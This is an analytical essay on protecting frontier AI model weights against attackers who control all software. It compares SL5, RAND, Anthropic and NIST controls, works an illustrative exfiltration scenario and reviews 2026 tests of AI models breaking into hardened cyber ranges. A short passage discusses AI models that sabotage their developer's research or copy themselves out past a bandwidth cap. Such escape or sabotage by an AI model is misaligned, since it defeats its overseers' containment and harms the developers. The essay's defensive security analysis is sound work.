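Several entries in the table can fail together because an accelerator's "firmware implements all other security mechanisms", as the draft puts it. Separation from the host (SC-49), the check on signed programs (SI-7(15)) and encryption on the links between accelerators (SC-8(1)) all depend on that firmware, and attestation may too. An attacker with one flaw in the signed firmware could therefore defeat all four controls, even if an auditor had confirmed that each was in place.

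Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A chip could pass all three and still have a flaw in its signed firmware. For a harder test, the manufacturer could sign malicious firmware for a few test chips. If the host still couldn't read the weights, SC-49 would belong in the hardware group.

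No current accelerator is known to pass this test, but a chip could be designed to. At each start, permanent code could block the host from one region of memory and lock that setting until the next restart. The weights would stay in that region, and the host would exchange requests and answers with the chip through a separate, open region. Hostile firmware could still copy weights into the open region. The chip's circuitry would have to prevent that too, which is much harder because the answers are computed from the weights.

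Developers would have to ask for such features early. Thiergart and colleagues point out that security features have to be in the design before a chip goes to the factory, and that hardware changes take years.

### Approved code and incoming data

Under CM-7(5), only programs that have passed testing and carry a valid signature may run in a weight enclave. The draft also bans interactive coding there, so researchers can't type in new commands. That removes an easy way in for an ordinary intruder. But when all the software is compromised, the attacker controls the programs that enforce the list of allowed software, and perhaps the computers that build and sign the code.

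Outside the enclaves, the draft lets AI models write and run their own research experiments, confined to separate physical or virtual machines. Virtual machines fail this test because a hypervisor, which is software, enforces their boundaries. A physical machine with no cable to its neighbours stays separate whatever software it runs.

Content screening is meant to catch poisoned training data and inputs that manipulate a model, but it may fail even when the software works. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They still require screening, along with isolating new data and investing in research. Because screening was already a weak guarantee, total software compromise removes less protection here than the table suggests.

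A developer could easily miss a stronger control such as SC-49. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline, a ready-made selection from the catalogue, and adapting it to AI. But according to CSF Tools' reference page *SC-49*, the control is in none of NIST's low, moderate or high baselines, so a developer has to add it deliberately.

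### Standards that assume a weaker attacker

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is meant to protect against organised criminals and insiders. It proposes 262 controls, adapted from the NIST catalogue, against 31 attack routes that they could feasibly use. RAND designed the framework so that a developer can introduce it in stages within six to twelve months.

That schedule limits which controls are possible. A developer can change login rules, encrypt files and restrict software within a year, but it can't get a new accelerator designed and manufactured in that time, and it would struggle to put up a shielded building. The framework probably relies heavily on software for this reason, although rules for staff can also be introduced quickly.

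A separate RAND guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, advises developers to use hardware-based encryption for stored weights, keep the weights on secure servers instead of local devices, and isolate that storage from outside access.

Anthropic's 2025 measures had a similar purpose. The company excluded from their scope states that target it specifically and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and could exploit flaws nobody else knows about. These attackers are the most likely to compromise most of the software.

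Anthropic required any employee who needed access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second person. The permission expired automatically. This makes a stolen password much less useful, but like any other approval workflow, it fails when all the software is compromised. Anthropic also allowed only approved programs on company devices, but it claimed only that this measure and its monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware".

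Anthropic also required partners that run its models to have equivalent protections, including multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, audit logs and penetration tests. These protections mostly depend on software as well.

The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson starts from a broader list of threats, including states, insiders and tampered firmware. But it leaves the building, its power and cooling, the site perimeter, the supply chain and the staff to another project, which excludes most physical and procedural controls. The remaining controls are mostly software, plus two hardware protections, a root of trust and confidential computing.

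Guo and Tomlinson also recommend "zero trust", an approach in which every user, device and program must repeatedly prove its identity and permissions. They say this prevents theft of the model even if one component is compromised. That may be right, but when every component is compromised, the attacker also controls the programs that check identities.

The next table sorts a sample of these measures in the same way as the SL5 controls.

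| Measure | Source | Group | Under total software compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person approves access to the weights | Anthropic | Software | Fails, because a program grants the access |
| Only approved programs on staff devices | Anthropic | Software | Fails |
| Signed code changes with extra review | Anthropic | Software | Fails, because the attacker can build a different version |
| Secure destruction of storage media | Anthropic | Procedure or software | Holds if staff shred the drive; fails if a program wipes it |
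| Isolated storage for weights | RAND | Physics or software | Holds only if no cable leads out |
| Hardware encryption of stored weights | RAND | Hardware or software | Can protect a stolen disk, but not a running server |
| Repeated identity checks | Guo and Tomlinson | Software | Fails |
| Hardware root of trust | Guo and Tomlinson | Hardware | Holds for the first code that runs |
| Rate-limited gateways | Guo and Tomlinson | Physics or software | Holds only if no program can raise the rate |
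| Human approval before a model goes into use | Guo and Tomlinson | Software | Fails if a program carries out the decision |

Only the root of trust clearly holds, and it protects just the start of the process. The SL5 draft does better because it is designed for a stronger attacker and could call for new buildings and chips. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate-limited gateways in one sentence, as an option for some high-security data centres. Thiergart and colleagues treat the rate cap as the hard limit when everything else has failed.

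The controls in the other documents are still useful against criminals. A criminal group with ten people and a million dollars is unlikely to take over every server, switch and management controller at once, and controls that run on software can stop it at many points. A company that spent the same money on a shielded room instead might be left open to an attacker with a stolen password. But it is dangerous to assume that a long list of controls against criminals will also work against a state.

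A developer that expects to need SL5 later also has to order the building and the chips while it is still working on SL3 controls such as passwords.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

Most of these documents add controls to a facility that has to do many jobs. RAND's 2026 design for a secure inference data centre instead limits the facility to running finished models.

Partitions divide the system into parts that have limited contact with each other, data diodes carry data between those parts, and formally verified protocols govern the messages that cross.

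Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. RAND calls for formal verification of the components that security depends on most, and for keeping features to a minimum. Fewer features make a component smaller, and small components are much easier to prove correct.

When all the software is compromised, the partitions survive where they are physically separate machines, and the diodes survive if their hardware has no way to send data back. Proving a protocol correct doesn't help if it runs as a program that the attacker can replace. If engineers build the same design as a fixed circuit, it counts as a hardware control, and the proof makes a flaw in that circuit less likely. RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit", which suggests that it intends this for at least some components.

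A proof also covers only what the specification mentions. If the specification describes the content of messages but not their timing, a component proven correct could still leak data through the timing of its messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device to erase such signals, along with data hidden in packet headers. The paper's main purpose is to let an outside auditor check what a data centre has been computing. Taps on every cable would record fingerprints of all the traffic, and the auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. If the attacker could not tamper with the taps, their records would also preserve evidence of a theft.

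RAND accepts that fixed software, little connectivity and restricted physical access rule out many general uses, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It considers the technology proven, but the next step it recommends is detailed design and prototyping. The parts therefore exist, but the complete design has not yet been tested.

If fixed software sits in memory that nothing can rewrite, a restart removes whatever the attacker added. But the developer can't quickly repair a flaw either, so an attacker who has found one can use it again after every restart. If "fixed" only means that staff have agreed not to install updates, it doesn't protect against an attacker who can write to the disk.

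Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar choices for an AI data centre that faces a state attacker. They used STPA, a method associated with the safety researcher Leveson, which starts from the losses an owner can't accept and works back to the rules that would prevent them. They listed the steps the data centre has to carry out, cut every step and feature they could, and repeated the exercise.

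They settled on custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, and as few people on site as possible. They also accepted that the service would be intermittent and its answers might arrive late. They think the usual approach of adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside". The two tables above partly support this view, since many of the failures involve programs that exist only to make a flexible system safe.

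### An attack with all the software hostile

Suppose a developer builds a facility along these lines. It holds one model of a terabyte. Requests come in through a fast diode, and answers leave through a second diode on a line that can't carry more than 100 kilobits per second. The servers are in shielded racks, two people are present whenever anyone enters, and an untouched master copy of the weights sits on a drive in a safe. (RAND's summary gives no such figures, so these are illustrative.)

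The attacker now controls every program inside the building, perhaps because someone altered the software before it arrived. The attacker also controls the outside computers that send requests and receive answers, but has nobody in the building.

An attacker can't send the weights out through the diode for requests, but can send them out slowly with the answers. Sending an uncompressed copy takes 2.5 years if the attacker takes over the whole line, and customers then stop getting answers on the first day. If the attacker uses only a tenth of the line to avoid attention, it takes 25 years. Compressing the model to 1.15 bits per parameter reduces that to about 3.6 years. The racks add little to the leak if they meet the full NSA specification, which calls for 100 decibels of shielding from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

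So the facility does its main job. But theft of the weights is only one of the things the attacker might want.

| What the attacker tries | What limits it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send out the weights | Capacity of the outbound line | 25 years for a plain copy, at a tenth of the line |
| Use the model | Capacity of the line and of the chips | Up to 50 million tokens a day, uncompressed |
| Change the model | Nothing, until staff restore the master copy | Wrong or harmful answers |
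| Steal documents and keys | Capacity of the outbound line | 3,600 ten-page documents a day |
| Erase data and stop the service | The master copy in the safe | No service until staff rebuild the system |

An attacker can benefit from the model without copying it, by using it in place. At 17 bits per token, a tenth of the line's capacity (10 kilobits per second) carries about 50 million tokens a day, equivalent to 500 books. Good compression could increase that tenfold. The developer's usage limits and monitoring don't apply, because they are software and all software is assumed to be compromised.

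A cap of 50 million tokens a day still allows more than 18 billion a year, which the attacker could use to train an imitation of the model. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect. A lower cap would reduce both problems, but it would also reduce how much output legitimate users get.

Homomorphic encryption would let the servers compute on the weights without decrypting them, but Anthropic and Pattern Labs judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference needs. Whoever controls the inference server can therefore run the model.

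The model could also be the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues consider AI models that sabotage their developer's research or try to copy themselves out, but the first version of their draft has no measures specific to such models. A cap would slow a model's escape just as it slows theft, but it wouldn't stop the model from doing harm from inside with the access it already has.

A cap on outbound data does not stop an attacker from changing the model. The attacker could make it give bad advice on one subject, or write code with hidden flaws for one customer. In a national security facility, this could do more damage than theft, because officials would keep trusting the model's answers.

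Staff can remove the drive, read it on a separate, clean computer, and compare the stored weights with the master copy. This check finds changes on the disk but misses changes the attacker makes only in the accelerators' memory, which disappear when the power goes off. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attackers used memory errors on graphics chips to make a model much less accurate.

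Another check is to send the same questions to a second facility with different hardware and software, and investigate when the answers differ. The attacker can try to recognise test questions and answer them correctly, so the staff should pick the test questions at random from real requests. The check works only if the second facility is not compromised.

An attacker who can send out only 10 kilobits per second can still steal small secrets. Ten pages of text take 24 seconds, so the attacker could take 3,600 such documents a day. A 256-bit key takes about 0.026 seconds. If the customers are intelligence analysts, their requests may be the most valuable secrets in the building.

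RAND wants its facility to keep algorithms and inference data confidential as well as weights. Algorithms and inference data are too small for the diodes and a slow line to protect, so their confidentiality depends on the verified protocols and the partitions between users. That protection fails if the protocols and partitions run as software and the attacker replaces them.

A facility that only runs finished models has fewer small secrets to lose than a research laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that ideas about how to build better models are spread over code, documents and people, which makes them harder to contain than weights. They say that protecting such ideas against highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Few of those people and documents need to be at a facility that only runs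 finished models.

An attacker who controls the storage can erase the weights, and one who controls the firmware may be able to damage equipment so that it won't restart. Guo and Tomlinson also describe attacks that overload a model with requests that need a lot of computing, and attacks that interfere with power and cooling.

Simple circuits can limit the physical damage. A temperature switch that cuts the power on its own will save the chips even if an attacker controls the cooling program, much as the protective circuits on the Therac-20 saved patients. Cutting the power also shuts down the service, which may be what the attacker wanted. That is tolerable for research that can wait a week, but if the system is used for emergency response, as RAND recommends, an outage during the emergency could be the worst outcome.

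The master copy in the safe lets the staff start again, provided they also have clean software and working machines. If it is kept in the same building, a fire could destroy it. A second copy elsewhere would survive the fire, but the developer would have to guard it as carefully as the first, even if it is encrypted, because the slow line doesn't protect the encryption key.

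## Is it right to plan for the compromise of all software?

Assuming the worst about the software does no harm when sorting controls on paper, which takes almost no effort. But a developer that builds for the worst, for example by putting its weights behind a slow line, loses research time every day and gains little if no attacker ever takes over most of its software. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how capable attackers are, and tests of AI models during 2026 considerably changed the evidence on that.

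### How well AI models break into networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and has AI models attack them. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate groups of Windows machines, for office work, management and research. The defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and attack-detection software on each machine.

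The models started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. They had to recover the password hash of the main administrator in the research group. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with the hash itself. AISI hadn't planted a route for them to find.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The run counts below come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results on two easier ranges, including those for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

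| Range | Defences | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Hardened | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | Hardened | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

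In RAND's scheme, the weakest class of attacker spends up to $1,000 on an operation, enough for five median runs. A hobbyist can't buy the version of the model that AISI tested, which had its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. But anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards, and open models aren't far behind. AISI tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found a narrower gap on cyber tasks than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models from most of 2025.

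AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

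These estimates are rough. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can't show where it would start to fail. The trend still matters to anyone planning a facility. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 8 months, it grows eightfold in two years, and if it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold. AISI says its curve isn't a prediction, but a developer who designs a 2028 facility against the attackers of 2026 is assuming that attackers won't improve in those two years, which is less plausible than the trend continuing.

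OpenAI's own figures also show fast progress. Its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden answer to find, rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Goryachev (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark*, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, up from 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's testing. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber risk "Critical", which Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, explains as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance.

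Irregular, the security firm formerly known as Pattern Labs, got a more mixed result on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. (The labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for a model.) Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, Elite. That failure is probably more relevant to well-protected weights than a perfect score on an easier test.

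### What the tests leave out

The Zero Energy range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched for alarms and no human or AI responded to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI's earlier ranges lacked defensive tools and did not penalize a model for setting off an alert. An attacker that doesn't have to avoid detection has a much easier job.

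The models also had some accidental help. A misconfigured router let them pose as a computer inside the network, so they could skip the outward-facing machines AISI had meant them to break into first. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that uses the hypervisor to protect login credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked recent months' security updates.

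Other differences make the test harder than real life. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Real networks have careless users and old equipment. AISI also expects better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide to improve the models' results. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

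Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The models' narrow goal is another reason for caution when applying the result to weights. They only needed the administrator's hash, which gives an attacker control of the Windows systems in one part of the network. They didn't have to take over the hypervisors, switches, management controllers or firmware, which total software compromise also includes.

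The tests therefore support only the claim that an unattended AI model can get through hardened, ordinary software for a few hundred dollars, at least while nobody is watching for attacks. No published test has shown one attacker controlling every layer of a data centre.

### Why layers of software can fail together

Software layers are rarely independent, because they often share code, administrators, passwords and a route for installing updates. When one layer is broken, the others may therefore not hold. An attacker who takes over the identity system can log in to the firewall, the hypervisor and the backup server without finding a flaw in any of them. A single mistake can also remove a whole layer without anybody noticing, as the Zero Energy router shows.

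Security products can make this worse, because they run with high privileges and connect to many machines. Google's threat analysts counted 75 flaws that attackers exploited in 2024 before a fix existed, and 20 of them were in security and networking products. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to a network monitoring program, which was a good starting point for an attack because it watched the rest of the network. About 18,000 customers installed the update.

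The NCSC advises putting services behind a corporate VPN, a gateway that remote users must log in to. This is sensible because one gateway is easier to maintain than fifty exposed services, but a flaw in the gateway exposes all fifty.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much independence matters. All the probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| How five layers fail | Calculation | Chance that all five fail |
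|---|---|---|
| Each independently, with probability 0.1 | 0.1^5 | 0.00001 |
| One layer fails with probability 0.1, which raises each of the others to 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.8^4 | 0.04 |
| The same, but the attacker can start with any layer | 0.82^5 − 0.72^5 | 0.18 |
| Each independently, but better attack tools raise the probability to 0.5 | 0.5^5 | 0.03 |

The chance of total failure is about four thousand times as high in the second row as in the top row, even though the developer has the same five products and each is just as hard to break on its own.

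In the third row, the attacker first tries each layer directly, with a 0.1 chance of success. If any attempt works, the attacker uses that foothold to try the remaining layers again, now with a 0.8 chance each. A layer then falls with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.82. The subtraction removes the cases in which every direct attack failed, because those cases leave the attacker without a foothold.

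In the last row, the layers fail more often because the same AI model is good at attacking all of them, even though they share no code or passwords. Buying from five suppliers is still worthwhile, but a developer can't assume that the five products will be as hard to break next year as they were last year.

These figures are also the best argument for controls that don't depend on software. Adding a sixth layer to the second row lowers the attacker's chance from 0.041 to 0.033 if the layer is another program that fails 80 percent of the time once the others have failed. The chance drops to 0.004 if the layer is instead a slow line or a missing cable that fails independently 10 percent of the time, perhaps because someone bribes a technician.

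### What real attackers need, and when defenders catch them

One argument against assuming that all software is compromised is that thieves rarely take over every layer, because they rarely have to. The Bybit thieves, for example, altered one file on another company's website. Someone who wants model weights might look for a forgotten copy or a stolen login long before attacking the firmware of a network switch, since each additional layer takes time and adds another chance of being caught.

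Developers may also have more basic problems. Thiergart (2025, *Security*) informally estimated in a May 2025 talk that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some at a much lower level. That estimate is old now, but a company in that position would gain more from fixing its login security than from shielding its server racks.

Detection also works better than it would if all software were compromised. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* describes a 2026 case in which AI agents got into an outside company's systems during testing. The company detected and contained the intrusion five days before the agents' developer connected the intrusion to its own tests. The company's monitoring was software, but the agents hadn't disabled it in time.

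The assumption of total software compromise skips this race, because it starts after the attacker has won. Suppose, again for illustration, that an attacker must get through five layers and that monitoring has a 30 percent chance of stopping the attack at each one. The attacker gets through all five with probability 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. If the attacker reaches the logging system after two layers and switches it off, the probability rises to 0.7^2, or 49 percent. Monitoring helps in both cases, but it helps more if the logs are hard to reach.

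How long this advantage lasts will probably depend on how fast defenders respond. A security team that takes a day to investigate an alarm would have responded after GPT-6.2 Astra's median run had finished. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if they can't monitor them. Haigh conceded that only the urgency of this advice is new.

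### AI on the defender's side

Defenders can use the same models. OpenAI's Aardvark scans a program's code, finds flaws and proposes fixes. In December 2025 it was in private testing and had already found new flaws in open-source projects. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that repair software. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

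A developer has some advantages over attackers. It has the source code for its own programs, and it can use its best model to look for flaws in them before anyone outside has access to that model. Each repair removes a flaw permanently. If the developer keeps finding and fixing flaws for long enough, attackers might run out of easy ones.

Nevo doubts that defenders will keep up without government help. Attackers can use a new tool the day they get it, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and install the repairs on systems that can't simply be shut down. He adds that a leading AI developer's codebase can include billions of lines. If a large system had 1,000 exploitable flaws and the developer found 99 percent of them, ten would remain, and an attacker might need only a few.

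Finding flaws also doesn't tell anyone when the last one is gone. For that, a developer needs a different method.

### Programs that come with a proof

Formal verification can rule out flaws by proving that a program meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and decides what memory each program can use. Klein and colleagues published the original proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The proof covers about 8,700 lines of C code, and a computer checks every step.

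The proof rules out whole families of flaws, such as writing past the end of a memory area, because the specification doesn't permit them. Later proofs showed that one program can't read or change another's memory without permission, and that the compiled program matches the C code on some processors. *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* argues more generally that a proof can block attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided that the specification is right.

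A DARPA programme tested seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. The organisers gave professional attackers full control of one section of the helicopter's software, and the attackers couldn't break out of that section into the flight controls. A developer would want a similar result in a data centre, where a small piece of software stays secure even when most of the rest is compromised.

But the proofs assume that the processor behaves as documented, and that parts of the startup code and some code written directly for the processor are correct. Devices that can write straight to memory need separate restrictions, and the proof that programs can't leak data to each other doesn't cover leaks through timing. Some of the attacks on hardware isolation violate these assumptions. Rowhammer changes memory that the proof treats as constant, and a compromised network card might write to memory without going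 through the kernel.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Kathleen Fisher of RAND and Byron Cook of Amazon's cloud division explain how assumptions, specifications and proofs work together to make software secure. If the assumptions or the specification contain an error, the system can be open to attack even though the proof is valid.

The other obstacle has been the size of the software. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly 435 lines per person-year, including work on reusable tools. At that rate, a billion lines would take more than two million person-years. *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* says the cost of verification has limited it to the simplest or most critical components. Atlas Computing, which published the paper, hopes that AI could spread verification widely in years instead of decades, but it promotes this approach, so its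 timetable may be optimistic.

The HighVoltage project, which RAND conceived and funded, will test whether AI can speed up verification. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, Galois and another firm, Math, Inc., will try to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program in the Linux kernel that encrypts traffic between machines. These lines handle the exchange in which two machines agree on their keys. At seL4's rate, verifying them would take nearly three person-years.

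AI suits this work because nobody has to trust the model that writes a proof. A small program checks each step, so a mistaken or dishonest model can waste time but can't get an invalid proof accepted, as long as the checker is sound and runs on an uncompromised machine. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* suggests that AI provers could greatly shorten projects such as Everest, an effort to verify the software behind secure web connections. It also argues that superintelligent attackers could make extreme hardening worthwhile.

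In a June 2026 study, RAND also examined the wider question of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a discussion page about the study.

### Does verified software need a group of its own?

Verified software belongs with other software under the sorting test, not in a fourth group next to physics, hardware and procedure. A program with a machine-checked proof is clearly different from an ordinary firewall, but the proof doesn't apply to whatever program an attacker replaces the verified one with.

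| Where the verified program sits | Can the attacker replace it? | Group | What the proof still contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an ordinary disk | Yes | Software | Nothing after the replacement |
| In updatable firmware | Yes, under total software compromise | Software | Fewer ways to get that far |
| In memory that nothing can rewrite | No | Hardware | Evidence that the permanent code has no exploitable flaw |
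| In a fixed circuit | No | Hardware | Evidence that the circuit's design is correct |

So verified software doesn't need a new group. Even permanent code keeps its guarantee only if the processor matches the model in the proof and other programs can't overwrite the running copy.

The proof is still very valuable for permanent code, because nobody can repair that code later. In 2019, a researcher published checkm8, an attack on the permanent startup code in several generations of iPhone. Apple could fix the flaw in new chips but not in phones it had already sold. A proof that covered the flaw would have exposed it before the chips left the factory.

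A proof of the verified program would also prevent an attacker from replacing that program on the disk if it covered every route to the disk, including the management controller, the update system and the startup code. People who want a fourth group could therefore object that the test is too strict. But such a system would be close to a fully verified computer, and developers don't run anything like that today. A small verified gateway with permanent code is a much more realistic goal.

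### What software-independent controls cost

Slow research is the cost that developers will probably notice most. Under the rules that Thiergart and colleagues propose for approved code, researchers can't simply change a program in a weight enclave and run it again. If each revision takes a day to approve and a researcher needs twenty revisions to find a bug, an afternoon's work becomes almost three weeks. (The approval time is illustrative.)

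In her talk, Thiergart said that splitting up information as strictly as US government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She also thought it would be extremely hard to get the best engineers to move to a data centre in the desert. That is one reason the draft allows remote offices on the protected network, but these offices need their own hardened rooms and guarded connections.

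Limited connectivity also costs money, because a developer earns much of its income from outside users. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running models for users at all under SL5. RAND says it could, but only in a dedicated facility that accepts tight restrictions.

Training across several sites may be the hardest practice to maintain, because couriers would have to carry large updates between sites on encrypted drives. Two sites that normally exchanged updates every 30 seconds would do so 2,880 times a day, while a daily courier would allow only one exchange. Researchers would have to find training methods that tolerate such long gaps, or train each model in a single building with enough power for a frontier training run.

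Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. He recommends starting with small pilots that would run finished models but not train new ones. He also says companies may spend too little on security even if it's worthwhile for society, because a company bears only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind its rivals if it invests alone.

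The controls differ greatly in price and in how much they disrupt research, though. The equipment for a slow line costs very little, and the main drawback is that the line can't carry the data some work needs. A shielded building costs a lot to construct but hardly slows anyone's research. New accelerators take years to design, but they could eventually protect the weights without changing how most researchers work.

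### Keeping the assumption for the last line of defence

A developer doesn't have to apply the assumption everywhere. It could rely on software for most of its security and require only the final barrier around the weights to hold when all the software has failed. The SL5 draft takes roughly this approach, setting a strict cap around the weight enclave and looser rules for experimental code in the larger network outside it.

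This version answers most of the objections. It assumes only that a developer can't tell in advance which layers will fail together, not that attackers often control every layer. Ordinary monitoring and repairs still stop most intruders early. The expensive restrictions apply to one small part of the company, where a single independent barrier does more good than another piece of software.

However, it leaves out some important assets. Algorithmic secrets still pass through any usable cap, and a cap doesn't prevent sabotage. Thiergart worries that if AI research becomes largely automated, a leading developer that loses weeks to an attack might never catch up. Apart from keeping a clean copy in a safe, defences against sabotage would still depend mostly on software.

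The final barrier also provides time rather than permanent safety. Thiergart says that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment could keep a model from escaping immediately while people look for a better solution. A slow line likewise delays a human thief but doesn't provide permanent protection.

On current evidence, this narrower use of the assumption is reasonable if stealing the weights would be a top priority for a state. AI models already defeat hardened software cheaply in tests where no one is defending it, and several layers of software can share the same weakness. For a less valuable model, or a company that hasn't yet secured its logins, the money would probably prevent more thefts if it were spent on other protections.

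A developer that isn't sure which case it's in can prepare without accepting all the restrictions now. Nevo calls this creating "optionality", and the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Staff rules and network settings can wait for that decision, but the developer has to order buildings and accelerators before then, while people still disagree about how likely the attack is.
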